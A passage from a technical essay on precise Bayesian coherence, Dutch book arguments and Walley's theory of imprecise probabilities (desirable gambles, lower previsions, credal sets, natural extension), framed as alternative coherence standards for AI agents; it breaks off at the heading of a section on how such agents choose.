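# Imprecise probabilities and infra-Bayesianism as alternative coherence standards for AI agents

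## What precise Bayesian coherence requires and assumes

Bayesian coherence is a standard of rationality for agents that must bet and act without knowing the true state of the world. An agent that meets it holds one probability distribution over the possible states, revises that distribution by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Many statisticians, economists and AI researchers treat this as the default account of how an ideal reasoner behaves. Under two rival coherence standards, an agent may hold a set of distributions instead of one. The first is the theory of imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book. The second is infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel that adds a new update rule and a theory of learning.

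A coherence standard is a condition on an agent's beliefs and choices that an observer can check without knowing which of the beliefs are true. Logical consistency is a familiar example, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti modelled his account of probability on it. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, remarked that it is not the role of logic to determine whether Socrates is a man or a tree, but someone who believes that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes has to accept that Socrates is a snake. In his view, probability theory constrains degrees of belief in the same way. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to rain in the Sahara tomorrow is probably wrong, but it may still be coherent.

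### De Finetti's theorem

Degrees of belief are hard to observe, so de Finetti replaced them with prices. A gamble is a bounded reward, measured in units of utility, that depends on which state of the world is true. The simplest gamble pays 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not. De Finetti called an agent's fair price for a gamble its prevision. If the agent is coherent, this price equals the gamble's expectation, which for the simplest gamble is the probability of the event. An agent whose price is 0.30 must be willing to buy or sell at that price. It will pay 3 lire for a promise of 10 if the event happens, or accept 3 lire to make that promise itself, and it will do the same at 10 or 100 times the stakes. An opponent chooses the gambles, the stakes, and whether the agent buys or sells.

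Suppose an agent pays 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. It spends 1.10 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. An opponent needs to know only the agent's prices to arrange this. A loss in every possible state is called a sure loss, and a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together produce a sure loss is called a Dutch book.

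Prices that are too low also expose the agent to a sure loss. If the agent's prices are 0.40 for rain and 0.50 for no rain, the opponent buys both bets from the agent for 0.90 and collects 1. De Finetti's example has three outcomes, a win, a draw and a loss in a competition, and a competitor can guarantee a profit unless the betting ratios add up to 1. With ratios of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, the competitor pays 90 lire to back all three outcomes and is certain to receive 100. With ratios of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the competitor takes the other side, collecting 110 lire and paying out 100 whatever the outcome.

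The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a general result covering all the axioms of probability. Prices admit a Dutch book whenever they break one of these rules: no event has a negative price; an event that must happen has price 1; and if two events exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate prices. Suppose an agent breaks the last rule by pricing rain at 0.30, snow at 0.20 and "rain or snow" at 0.40, where rain and snow cannot both occur. An opponent sells the agent the two separate bets for a total of 0.50 and buys the combined bet from it for 0.40. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the agent loses 0.10.

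In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse theorem, that if an agent's prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. When prices equal probabilities, every bet has expected value zero, so any finite sum of bets does too and therefore cannot be negative in every state. The converse gives the agent a reason to satisfy the axioms, because without it the agent might be vulnerable to a sure loss whatever it believed.

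It is less clear how much this threat matters, since an agent can refuse to bet and a clever opponent may never turn up. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that incoherent prices expose an agent to sure gains as much as to sure losses, because an opponent could take the losing side of the same trades. He repairs the argument by letting the agent accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A better reading goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 traced the fault to the agent's evaluations, since its choices would depend on how someone presented the options. The agent above values "rain or snow" differently from the two bets that add up to it, which is a defect even if nobody ever exploits it.

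This reading still assumes that the value of several bets taken together is the sum of their separate values, which may not hold when bets are measured in money. A man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Measuring bets in utility avoids this problem by assuming from the start that their values add.

### One price for buying and selling

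The first rain book, at 0.60 and 0.50, required only that the agent buy at those prices. The second, at 0.40 and 0.50, required the agent to sell at those prices. An agent that will buy a bet on rain for 0.40 and a bet on no rain for 0.50, but will sell each only for more, cannot lose to the second book. Avoiding sure loss therefore requires the agent's buying prices for an event and its opposite to add up to no more than 1. To get a sum of exactly 1, de Finetti must also assume that for every gamble the agent has one price at which it will both buy and sell. Imprecise probabilities and infra-Bayesianism both reject this assumption.

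Precise Bayesian coherence assumes that an agent will either buy or sell any gamble at any given price. Seamus Bradley states this formally in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities: for every gamble *f* and every price α, if the agent does not accept *f* − α (buying *f* at α), then it accepts α − *f* (selling *f* at α). The highest price at which the agent is committed to buying *f*, called the lower prevision in later literature, therefore equals the lowest price at which it is committed to selling *f*.

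The statistician Cedric Smith dropped the premise in 1961. As Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) describe in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, Smith's agent has a buying price and a higher selling price, and it may decline to trade at prices between them. The agent from two paragraphs ago is an example. Buying a bet on no rain for 0.50 has the same payoffs as selling a bet on rain for 0.50, so this agent will buy a bet on rain at 0.40, sell one at 0.50, and do neither at 0.45. De Finetti's theory is the special case in which the buying and selling prices are equal.

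The philosopher Brian Hedden has shown that the argument still relies on this premise if we drop talk of buying and selling and say only that an agent should regard a bet as fair when its expected value is zero. The usual formula for expected value weights the payoff if an event happens by the agent's degree of belief in it, *q*, and the payoff if it does not by 1 − *q*. Using the formula therefore assumes that the agent's degree of belief in "no rain" is 1 minus its degree of belief in "rain". For a single event, satisfying that equation is what it means to be precise. The theorem still holds, but using it to argue that an agent ought to be precise comes close to assuming the conclusion.

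De Finetti did not think the premise described real people. In a 1962 paper that Vicig and Seidenfeld summarise, he and the American statistician Leonard Savage conceded that nobody is willing to take every bet the theory prescribes. They attributed the prices to an idealised agent that has thought the matter through, and compared a person's vagueness about them to measurement error. Their example was a triangle for which we know only the lengths of the longest and shortest sides. Those lengths fix only a range for the area, but the triangle still has a definite area.

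The comparison works only if an agent's fair price exists before anyone measures it, as a triangle's area does. But the dispute is about whether an agent with almost no evidence has a fair price before someone forces it to name one, so the comparison does not help to settle it. De Finetti and Savage may also have been less strict about precision than this suggests. Zappia argues in *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning* that they allowed an interval of initial probabilities to have normative relevance in some cases.

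### Updating and choosing

Conditionalization is the rule for changing probabilities over time. On learning *E*, the agent's new probability for *H* should be its old probability for *H* and *E* together, divided by its old probability for *E*. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits the philosopher David Lewis with the Dutch book argument for planning to update this way. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.20 to the barometer falling overnight and 0.50 to rain given that it falls, but plans to move to 0.60 for rain if it sees the barometer fall. A worked example by Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, shows how an opponent can guarantee that such an agent loses money. The agent pays 0.02 for a bet that returns 0.10 if the barometer falls. It also sells, for 0.50, a 1-unit bet on rain that is canceled if the barometer doesn't fall. If the barometer doesn't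 fall, the agent loses the 0.02 it paid. If the barometer falls, the agent buys back the rain bet at its new price of 0.60, losing 0.10 on rain and gaining 0.08 on the barometer, for a net loss of 0.02. The opponent must know the agent's plan in advance, and the theorem holds only under conditions on what the agent might learn, which J. Dmitri Gallow (2019) calls non-trivial in an abstract listed on PhilArchive.

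The remaining part of the standard turns beliefs into actions. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the largest total. Ramsey's justification starts from preferences. An agent whose preferences among options satisfy certain axioms will choose as if it had degrees of belief that obey the probability axioms. De Finetti and Savage give an example, which Vicig and Seidenfeld updated to euros. An agent may buy any of 200 tickets. One hundred of them, priced at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 euros, each pay 100 euros if event *A* happens. The other hundred have the same prices and each pay 100 euros if *A* does not happen. If the agent's probability for *A* is 0.63, it maximises expected value by buying the 63 cheapest tickets on *A* and the 37 cheapest against it. It spends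 2,719 euros and makes a net gain of 3,581 euros if *A* happens and 981 euros if not.

De Finetti and Savage meant the tickets as an argument for precision. They compared this agent with one in Smith's style that buys bets on *A* only up to 0.53 and sells only from 0.73. Judging each ticket by those prices, the second agent buys 53 tickets on *A* and 27 against. It ends 3,491 euros ahead if *A* is true and 891 if *A* is false, which is 90 euros less than the first agent in either case. The difference comes from the tickets it passed up, ten on *A* and ten against, which together cost 910 euros and pay 1,000 whatever happens. The second agent has forgone a sure gain but has not suffered a sure loss, so de Finetti's theorem about losses does not cover its fault. Vicig and Seidenfeld blame the decision rule, which they consider myopic because the agent weighs every ticket alone. That seems right,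 since an agent with the same two prices would take the twenty tickets if someone offered them as a bundle. But the example does show that a pair of prices does not by itself tell an agent how to choose, whereas a single probability together with the expectation rule always does.

Accuracy arguments, which score degrees of belief by their distance from the truth and not by what they cost in bets, also support precision.

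### What coherence leaves open

An agent can satisfy all of this and still have no good reason for the probabilities it assigns. One form of this problem is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot form such a group because the situation is nearly unique. An insurer with the fire records of ten thousand similar houses faces risk, while a founder about to sell a kind of product nobody has sold before faces uncertainty. In current usage, Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability.

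A precise agent must still assign a single probability to the new product's success. If it chooses 0.5, it will accept and refuse the same bets on the product as on a fair coin. A Bayesian can reply that the two probabilities will respond differently to later evidence, since a month of sales figures would move the first a long way and another toss of the coin would not move the second. That is true, but it does not help an agent that has to act before the figures arrive. Knight supports the imprecise camp less than the term "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. He held that a person making an isolated decision expresses an estimate as a probability and feels towards it as towards any other, so the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct. Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments later became the best-known case against that view.

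The other gap concerns learning. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses; where it fails, the setting is non-realizable. For example, an agent might watch a coin-tossing machine that alternates heads and tails. Its hypotheses cover every possible bias of the coin, but they all assume that the tosses are independent. After a thousand tosses, five hundred of them heads, the agent is almost certain that the coin is fair and still offers even odds on the next toss, although the result is predictable. Someone who has noticed the pattern will win every bet. This is not a Dutch book, because the agent would have won each of those bets if the coin had landed the other way, and it has conditionalized correctly throughout.

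This kind of gap is hard for an AI system to avoid because the system is only part of the world it acts in. Other misspecified priors can fail in worse ways than this one does.

Any rival standard can be judged by three tests. The oldest is whether the agent avoids sure loss, meaning that no opponent can assemble a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose in every state. The second is whether the agent chooses differently under Knightian uncertainty, when it has no grounds for a probability, than when the probability is known, and whether it benefits from doing so. The third is how well the agent performs when none of its hypotheses is true. De Finetti's agent passes the sure-loss test, at least for finite sets of bets. It treats Knightian uncertainty as risk, and its coherence guarantees nothing about how much reward it will collect when all its hypotheses are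 false.

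## Walley's axioms, lower previsions and credal sets

Walley's theory of imprecise probability keeps de Finetti's method of inferring an agent's beliefs from the bets it would take, but follows Smith's 1961 proposal to allow separate buying and selling prices. *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2017) credits P. M. Williams with formalising Smith's proposal in 1975 with axioms and a definition of coherence. According to *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015), Williams's paper went largely unnoticed until Walley made it the basis of his 1991 book.

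Williams asked only whether an agent finds a gamble desirable, meaning that it is disposed to accept it, and derived from the answers the prices that de Finetti had asked for directly. Walley adopted this starting point. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) later argued that sets of desirable gambles may be the best foundation for the subject, because they retain information that the other models lose. Walley also introduced the theory to AI researchers in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), which compared it with ordinary probability, belief functions and fuzzy logic's possibility measures as ways for a program to represent uncertainty.

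### Four axioms for desirable gambles

Let D be the set of gambles an agent finds desirable, with all rewards in units of utility. In the version used by de Cooman, in *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models and their behavioural interpretation*, D is coherent if it meets four conditions:

1. Zero: the gamble that pays nothing in every state is not in D.
2. Partial gain: every gamble that never loses, and wins in at least one state, is in D.
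3. Sum: if *f* and *g* are in D, then *f* + *g* is in D.
4. Scaling: if *f* is in D and λ is a positive number, then λ*f* is in D.

The zero axiom is partly a matter of definition, since desiring a gamble means preferring it to doing nothing, and the zero gamble is the same as doing nothing. Together with the other axioms, it also implies that a coherent agent desires no gamble that can lose but cannot win. Suppose an agent desired a gamble that loses 1 if it rains and otherwise pays nothing. By the partial-gain axiom, the agent also desires the opposite gamble, which wins 1 if it rains and never loses. The two add up to zero, so the sum axiom would place the zero gamble in D, which the zero axiom forbids. Walley's own list excludes these losing gambles directly.

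The partial-gain axiom seems hard to dispute, since it covers only free chances of winning something, but de Finetti's theory lets an agent turn such chances down. If the agent gives an event probability zero, its fair price for a bet on the event is also zero, and it has no reason to prefer a free bet to nothing. The philosopher Abner Shimony objected to this in 1955, and later writers, including Rudolf Carnap, wanted to require that every possible event have positive probability. That requirement is severe, because no distribution can give positive probability to every point where a dart might land. Zaffalon and Miranda observe that the desirability axioms avoid this dilemma by allowing an event to have probability zero while a free bet on it remains desirable.

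The argument for the sum axiom is that holding *f* and *g* together pays, in every state, the total of what they pay separately. An agent that wants each should therefore want both together, provided that having one doesn't change the value of the other. The theory depends heavily on this axiom because a Dutch book is a sum of bets. If accepting each bet didn't commit an agent to accepting their sum, the agent couldn't be faulted for losing on the sum.

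Scaling means the agent's willingness to accept a gamble doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. The sum axiom already covers doubling and tripling a gamble. Scaling extends this to fractions, so an agent willing to bet at stakes of 100 must also be willing to bet at stakes of 1 or 0.37.

The four axioms imply that if an agent desires *f*, it also desires any gamble *g* that pays at least as much as *f* in every state, because *g* is *f* plus a gamble that never loses.

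The axioms also make D a convex cone. With two states, each gamble is a point in a plane, with its payoff if it rains on one axis and its payoff if it doesn't on the other. If an agent will buy a bet on rain for 0.40 and a bet on no rain for 0.50, its desirable gambles fill a wedge with its tip at zero. The wedge contains the quarter of the plane where neither payoff is negative, and extends beyond it on both sides because the agent will risk some losses.

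### Utility and money

The sum and scaling axioms do not hold for bets made in money. A man who needs to keep his bus fare would accept either of two bets but not both if losing both would leave him without the fare, which violates the sum axiom. Many people would risk $10 to win $11 on a coin toss but would refuse to risk $100,000 to win $110,000, which violates the scaling axiom.

Walley's theory avoids these cases by measuring rewards in utility. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates the theory with a game-show contestant, Jack, who has already won 50,000 euros and may now play for prizes of up to 10,000. Jack has the 50,000 only so that the example can treat euros as utility, which is reasonable when the stakes are small compared with what a person already has.

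Changing the units does not answer every version of the objection. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that can be framed as a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays 1 million whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, 5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and 1 million on the remaining 89. The second choice is the same except that those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second.

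No utility scale fits both preferences. In Walley's theory an agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when *f* − *g* is desirable. Subtracting one option from the other cancels the 89 tickets and leaves the same gamble in both choices, so the agent has to choose the same way each time.

*Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) measures rewards in money and keeps the requirements that possible gains are desirable and possible losses without gains are not. It replaces the sum and scaling axioms with a closure operator, a rule that takes the gambles an agent has accepted and returns all the gambles the agent is thereby committed to accepting. The rule must include the original gambles in its output, must not drop any gambles from that output when the agent accepts more, and must add nothing new when applied to its own output. Adding and rescaling gambles is one such rule, and it recovers Walley's theory.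 Other rules allow the Allais choices.

This freedom has two drawbacks. First, the paper acknowledges that under a general closure operator, judgements about how likely things are cannot always be separated from judgements about how much they are worth. The agent may therefore have no beliefs that can be described apart from its tastes. Second, the agent can be open to sure loss. Suppose the rule adds only gambles that are at least as good as one the agent already accepts. The agent can then coherently desire both a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 2 if it doesn't, and a bet that loses 2 if it rains and wins 1 if it doesn't. If it takes both, it loses 1 whether or not it rains.

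A defender can reply that the agent never agreed to take both bets, and that the man at the bus stop would be right to check his pocket before accepting a second. That is reasonable, but it means the agent has to evaluate every new bet against everything it already holds. The objection does show that the linear axioms misdescribe how people value money. They remain defensible as a condition on gambles in utility, though anyone who finds the Allais choices rational has a reason to reject them. The results below all rely on these axioms.

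### From desirable gambles to prices

Paying a price *p* for a gamble *f* leaves the agent with the gamble *f* − *p*. The agent's lower prevision for *f*, written L(*f*), is therefore

L(*f*) = sup { *p* : *f* − *p* is in D }.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no acceptable price exceeds. An agent with L(*f*) = 0.40 will buy *f* at any price below 0.40, but the formula leaves open whether it will buy at exactly 0.40. Selling *f* for *p* leaves the agent with *p* − *f*, so the upper prevision is

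U(*f*) = inf { *p* : *p* − *f* is in D },

where the infimum, inf, is the matching lower limit. Since selling *f* for *p* is the same transaction as buying −*f* for −*p*, the two are related by U(*f*) = −L(−*f*), and one of them is enough to determine the other. When *f* is a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, its lower and upper previsions are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

Three properties of L follow from the axioms. L(*f*) is at least the worst payoff of *f*, because buying *f* for less than that makes a profit in every state. Scaling gives L(λ*f*) = λL(*f*) for positive λ. Finally, L(*f* + *g*) ≥ L(*f*) + L(*g*), because if the agent will buy *f* for *p* and *g* for *q*, the sum axiom commits it to buying the pair for *p* + *q*. This inequality can be strict. An agent that knows nothing about tomorrow's weather may pay nothing for a bet on rain or for a bet on no rain,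 but it should be willing to pay any price below 1 for the two together.

In de Finetti's theory, an agent's probabilities for events fix its prices for all other gambles. Walley uses a football example to show that lower probabilities don't do this, which is why his theory has to be about gambles. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements give lower probabilities of 1/3, 1/4 and 0 for a win, a draw and a loss, and upper probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. The ranges don't preserve the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw, because they also allow probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. As a result, a gamble that gains 1 if the team wins and loses 1 if it draws has a lower prevision of 0 under the original judgements, but −1/6 if only the ranges are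 known.

### Two ways for prices to go wrong

In practice people often begin with prices. Someone states a lower prevision for each gamble on some list, and we want to know whether the prices fit together. Avoiding sure loss is the weaker condition. It requires that for every finite selection of gambles *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ from the list, and all non-negative stakes λ₁, …, λₙ,

sup over states ω of Σ λₖ [*f*ₖ(ω) − L(*f*ₖ)] ≥ 0.

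Each bracket is the net payoff from buying one gamble at its stated price, and the sum is the net payoff of the whole purchase. If the supremum were negative, the purchase would lose at least some fixed amount in every state. For bets on an event and its opposite, the condition reduces to the earlier requirement that the two buying prices sum to at most 1.

Jack's game show provides an example. He draws a ball from an urn, and three prizes depend on its colour:

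| Prize, in euros | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Third | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

If Jack is willing to pay 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he can end up paying 10,500 for a pair that never returns more than 10,000, so his prices incur a sure loss.

Coherence is a stronger condition. It requires that for any gamble *f*₀ on the list and any non-negative λ₀, as well as any selection and stakes as before,

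sup over states ω of { Σ λₖ [*f*ₖ(ω) − L(*f*ₖ)] − λ₀ [*f*₀(ω) − L(*f*₀)] } ≥ 0.

Setting λ₀ to zero gives the condition for avoiding sure loss. If the inequality fails for some positive λ₀, then buying *f*₀ at its stated price is better in every state, by some fixed margin, than a purchase the agent already accepts. The agent should have been willing to pay more for *f*₀, so its stated price was not the highest it is committed to paying.

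Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and might both fail to happen. An agent states lower probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B, and 0.5 for "A or B". These prices avoid sure loss because, if A, B and "neither" have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, none of the three bets has a negative expected value at its stated price, so no combination of them can lose in every state. But the prices are incoherent. Buying the bets on A and B costs 0.6 and pays exactly what a bet on "A or B" pays, so the agent is already committed to paying up to 0.6 for that payoff, but states that it will pay at most 0.5. In the formula, the net gain from the bets on A and B, minus the net gain from the bet on "A or B", is −0.1 in every state.

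A precise agent with the same kind of mismatch, such as the agent that underpriced "rain or snow", suffers a sure loss because an opponent can make it sell the combined bet at its stated price. When the stated prices are only buying prices, no opponent can force that sale, so the agent is inconsistent but avoids the sure loss. For example, it might refuse to pay 0.55 for a bet on "A or B" even though it would pay up to 0.60 in total for separate bets on A and B that together give the same payoff.

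Inconsistencies can be harder to spot. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives an example with three outcomes whose lower probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while each pair of outcomes has a lower probability of 0.6. No pair is priced below the sum of its two members' prices. But a bet on outcome 1 or 2, bought together with a bet on outcome 1 or 3, costs 1.2 and returns 2 if outcome 1 occurs and 1 otherwise. Since a return of 1 is guaranteed, the remaining 0.2 buys a bet on outcome 1, so the stated price of 0.1 is too low.

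### Natural extension

Stated prices that avoid sure loss but are incoherent can be corrected. Natural extension, which Walley made central to his theory, gives every gamble the highest price that the stated prices already commit the agent to paying:

E(*f*) = sup over selections and stakes of inf over states ω of { *f*(ω) − Σ λₖ [*g*ₖ(ω) − L(*g*ₖ)] }.

The *g*ₖ are gambles from the agent's list. A price *p* qualifies if *f* − *p* pays at least as much in every state as some purchase the agent already accepts. In the example with A and B, natural extension raises the price of "A or B" from 0.5 to 0.6, because buying both single bets justifies 0.6 and no combination justifies more. It leaves the prices for A and B at 0.3. If the original prices are coherent, natural extension changes none of them.

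The same formula also gives prices for gambles that were not on the list. Suppose Jack will pay 5,000 euros for the first prize and a revised 4,000 for the second, and the show then offers him the third. Miranda calculates that these prices commit Jack to paying up to 2,800 for it. To check this, suppose he buys a one-fifth share of the second prize for 800. He loses 800 on green, gains 200 on red and gains 1,000 on black. Buying the third prize for 2,800 gives him −800, 200 and 1,200, which is at least as good whichever colour he draws. When there are finitely many states and stated prices, a computer can find such prices by linear programming.

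If the stated prices incur a sure loss, the formula returns an infinite price for every gamble. This resembles the rule of classical logic that a contradiction implies everything, and de Cooman develops the comparison in detail. In his account, avoiding sure loss corresponds to logical consistency, natural extension corresponds to deducing the consequences of one's premises, and coherence corresponds to having already deduced all of them. A precise probability corresponds to a complete theory, which would become inconsistent if one added any sentence it doesn't already contain.

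De Finetti defended his standard by comparing it with logic, but a person can be logically consistent without having an opinion on every sentence. By that comparison, requiring an agent to price every gamble goes beyond consistency. The comparison is limited, though, because an agent, unlike a set of sentences, has to act and may need more than consistency to act well.

### The lower envelope theorem

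Lower previsions seem to have little to do with probability distributions, since the axioms mention only gambles and what the agent would accept. The lower envelope theorem connects them. For a list of stated prices L, let M be the set of all probability distributions under which every gamble on the list has an expected value of at least its stated price. Then:

- L avoids sure loss if and only if M contains at least one distribution.
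- L is coherent if and only if, for every gamble *f* on the list, L(*f*) is the lowest expected value of *f* under any distribution in M.

M is closed and convex, so when it is nonempty it is a credal set. Walley's version of the theorem adds that coherent lower previsions on all gambles correspond one to one with credal sets. The natural extension E(*f*) is the lowest expected value of *f* over M. For example, Jack's prices of 5,000 and 4,000 are consistent with an urn that holds two green balls, eight red and no black. With that urn, the third prize is worth 2,800 euros on average, and no allowed mixture of colours makes it worth less. The formula gave the same price without using probabilities.

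With finitely many states, the main idea of the proof is geometric. The gambles the agent is committed to accepting form a cone, and if the agent avoids sure loss, this cone contains no gamble that loses in every state. A flat surface through zero can then separate the cone from those losing gambles. The surface assigns each state a nonnegative weight. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights form a probability distribution under which every gamble in the cone has an expected value of at least zero. When the agent is coherent, there are enough such surfaces to recover each of its prices exactly.

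The theorem also shows why a coherent agent is safe from any Dutch book that an opponent offers all at once. Suppose the opponent picks a finite set of bets that the agent's prices commit it to accepting, where selling a gamble counts as buying the opposite gamble. Let P be any distribution in the credal set. Each gamble *f* the agent buys has an expected value of at least L(*f*) under P, and the agent pays at most L(*f*), so each bet has an expected value of at least zero. The total then also has an expected value of at least zero, so it can't lose in every state. Lehman and Kemeny used essentially the same argument to show that precise probabilities are safe, except that their bets had an expected value of exactly zero.

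The agent does not have to believe that P is correct, or even know which distribution the argument uses. The argument works with any member of the credal set, so it requires only that the set be nonempty. Avoiding sure loss therefore protects the agent from a one-shot Dutch book just as well as coherence does. Coherence has the separate benefit of making the prices consistent with one another.

The protection covers only bets that the agent is committed to accepting. An agent whose lower and upper probabilities for rain are 0.40 and 0.50 is not committed either way on buying a bet on rain at 0.48 or selling one at 0.42, and if it does both it loses 0.06. Whether it might do both depends on how it chooses when a price falls between its two probabilities. The argument also assumes that one credal set covers every bet, which may not be true if the offers arrive one after another while the agent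 is learning. The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from passing up a sure gain, as Smith's agent did by judging its tickets one at a time.

A credal set represents only what can be inferred from the agent's prices. Walley's example is a fair coin tossed twice, where an unknown mechanism may link the tosses. One person knows that the second toss either always copies the first or always reverses it, but not which. Another person knows nothing about how the tosses are related and allows every mixture of those two possibilities. They have different information, but every gamble has the same lowest expected value for both, so their prices are the same. Defining credal sets as convex therefore treats the two people as having the same belief.

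### Where buying and selling prices meet

For a coherent agent, L(*f*) is never greater than U(*f*), because otherwise it would buy *f* for more than it would sell it for. When the two are equal, their common value is de Finetti's fair price. If they are equal for every gamble, the price of a sum must be the sum of the prices, because buying prices obey L(*f* + *g*) ≥ L(*f*) + L(*g*) and selling prices obey U(*f* + *g*) ≤ U(*f*) + U(*g*). For bets on events, this gives the addition rule for probabilities. The credal set then contains a single distribution. In the two-state picture, the wedge widens to a half-plane, and the agent will either buy or sell at almost any price.

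An agent at the other extreme desires only the gambles that the partial-gain axiom guarantees. Its lower prevision for any gamble is the gamble's worst payoff, its credal set contains every distribution, and its probability for rain runs from 0 to 1. This agent is coherent too. It avoids sure loss by declining every bet on which it could lose anything, and it would still decline them after a lifetime of weather records if it never narrowed its credal set.

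Coherence is therefore a weak standard, and Walley accepted that rational belief may require more. Miranda's survey distinguishes internal rationality, which means that an agent's beliefs fit together, from external rationality, which means that they fit the evidence. Coherence covers only the internal kind. Imprecision matters for the external kind because it lets an agent with little evidence avoid stating a number that the evidence does not support. But no axiom requires the agent to become more precise when the evidence is good.

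Miranda also distinguishes two reasons for buying and selling prices to differ. In one case the agent has a fair price but hasn't worked it out exactly, for lack of time or skill. In the other it has no preference between buying and selling at prices in the gap. De Finetti and Savage had only the first case in mind when they compared vague probabilities to a triangle with one unmeasured side. The mathematics is the same for both. A credal set can represent candidates for the agent's true probability, or a belief with no exact probability behind it. The axioms rule out a Dutch book without settling which reading is right.

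### Events of probability zero

Credal sets and lower previsions carry the same information. A set of desirable gambles can carry slightly more, because it records whether the agent accepts gambles whose lower prevision is exactly zero. This matters when the agent learns something it had given probability zero.

Walley defines the agent's lower prevision for *f* given an event B, written L(*f* | B), as the supremum of the prices *p* for which the agent now desires a gamble that pays *f* − *p* if B happens and nothing otherwise. The credal set determines L(*f* | B) when the lower probability of B is positive, but may not when that probability is zero.

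In the coin example, suppose the agent learns that the two tosses came up the same. This event has probability zero if the second toss always reverses the first, so its lower probability is zero. Now suppose a gamble wins 2 on two heads, loses 1 on two tails, and pays nothing if the tosses differ. Its expected value is 0.5 if the second toss copies the first and 0 if it reverses it, so its lower prevision is zero. Two agents with the same credal set can disagree about whether this gamble is desirable.

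Walley constructs coherent sets of desirable gambles for two such agents, who share the same credal set. After learning that the tosses matched, the agent that rejected the gamble has a probability for two heads that ranges from 0 to 1, while the agent that accepted it, along with similar gambles, has a probability of exactly 1/2. The credal set alone therefore does not determine their updated probabilities.

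Someone who prefers credal sets could get the answer 1/2 by discarding the distribution that made the event impossible. This fails if every distribution in the set gives the event probability zero, as usually happens when the data are measurements on a continuous scale. A precise distribution has the same difficulty, since Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Walley defends the extra detail by arguing that a difference too small to affect any price beforehand can matter once the event has happened. He also thought that lower previsions were adequate for the great majority of applications in which utilities are known, so a user of credal sets loses little in most problems.

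### Where Walley and Williams disagree

Williams's and Walley's theories essentially coincide when there are finitely many states. They differ over infinitely many because Walley's 1991 theory adds an axiom, conglomerability. When the possible states are divided into separate cases, this axiom requires the agent to desire a nonzero gamble *f* if, for every case, the gamble that pays *f* in that case and nothing otherwise is either desirable to the agent or zero. The sum axiom already guarantees this for finitely many cases, but not for infinitely many, because it applies only to finite sums.

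Suppose a fair coin decides which of two machines prints a whole number. On heads, the first machine prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. On tails, the second machine prints a number, and the agent believes that every whole number is equally likely, so each has probability zero. De Finetti allowed beliefs like this because he required probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. Before seeing the number, the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2. After seeing any number, the agent will be certain that the coin landed heads, because every number has a positive probability after heads and zero probability after tails.

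An opponent can exploit this with infinitely many bets. The agent will sell a bet on heads for 0.60. For each whole number, it will also buy a bet on heads for 0.90 that is void unless the machine prints that number. Exactly one of those purchases takes effect, and its payoff cancels that of the bet the agent sold. The agent has paid 0.90 and received 0.60, so it loses 0.30 whatever happens. No finite set of these bets guarantees a loss, because the coin could land tails and the machine could print a number that none of the selected purchases covers. The agent is therefore coherent by Williams's standard but violates Walley's.

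Walley defends the extra axiom by arguing that an agent that would accept a gamble in every possible case has no reason to refuse it now. De Finetti rejected the axiom. As Miranda's survey explains, for a precise prevision that takes infinitely many values, imposing the axiom for every way of dividing up the states amounts to requiring probabilities to add up over infinitely many events, and de Finetti denied that rationality requires this.

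Walley's stronger standard is harder to work with. Under Williams's definition, coherent conditional prices always have a smallest coherent extension to other gambles and are the lower envelope of precise ones. With infinitely many cases, both results can fail under Walley's definition, and a set of prices may have no coherent extension. An agent that meets Williams's definition is safe from any finite Dutch book, but an opponent able to place infinitely many bets at once may still be able to guarantee it a loss.

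## How an agent with a set of probabilities chooses

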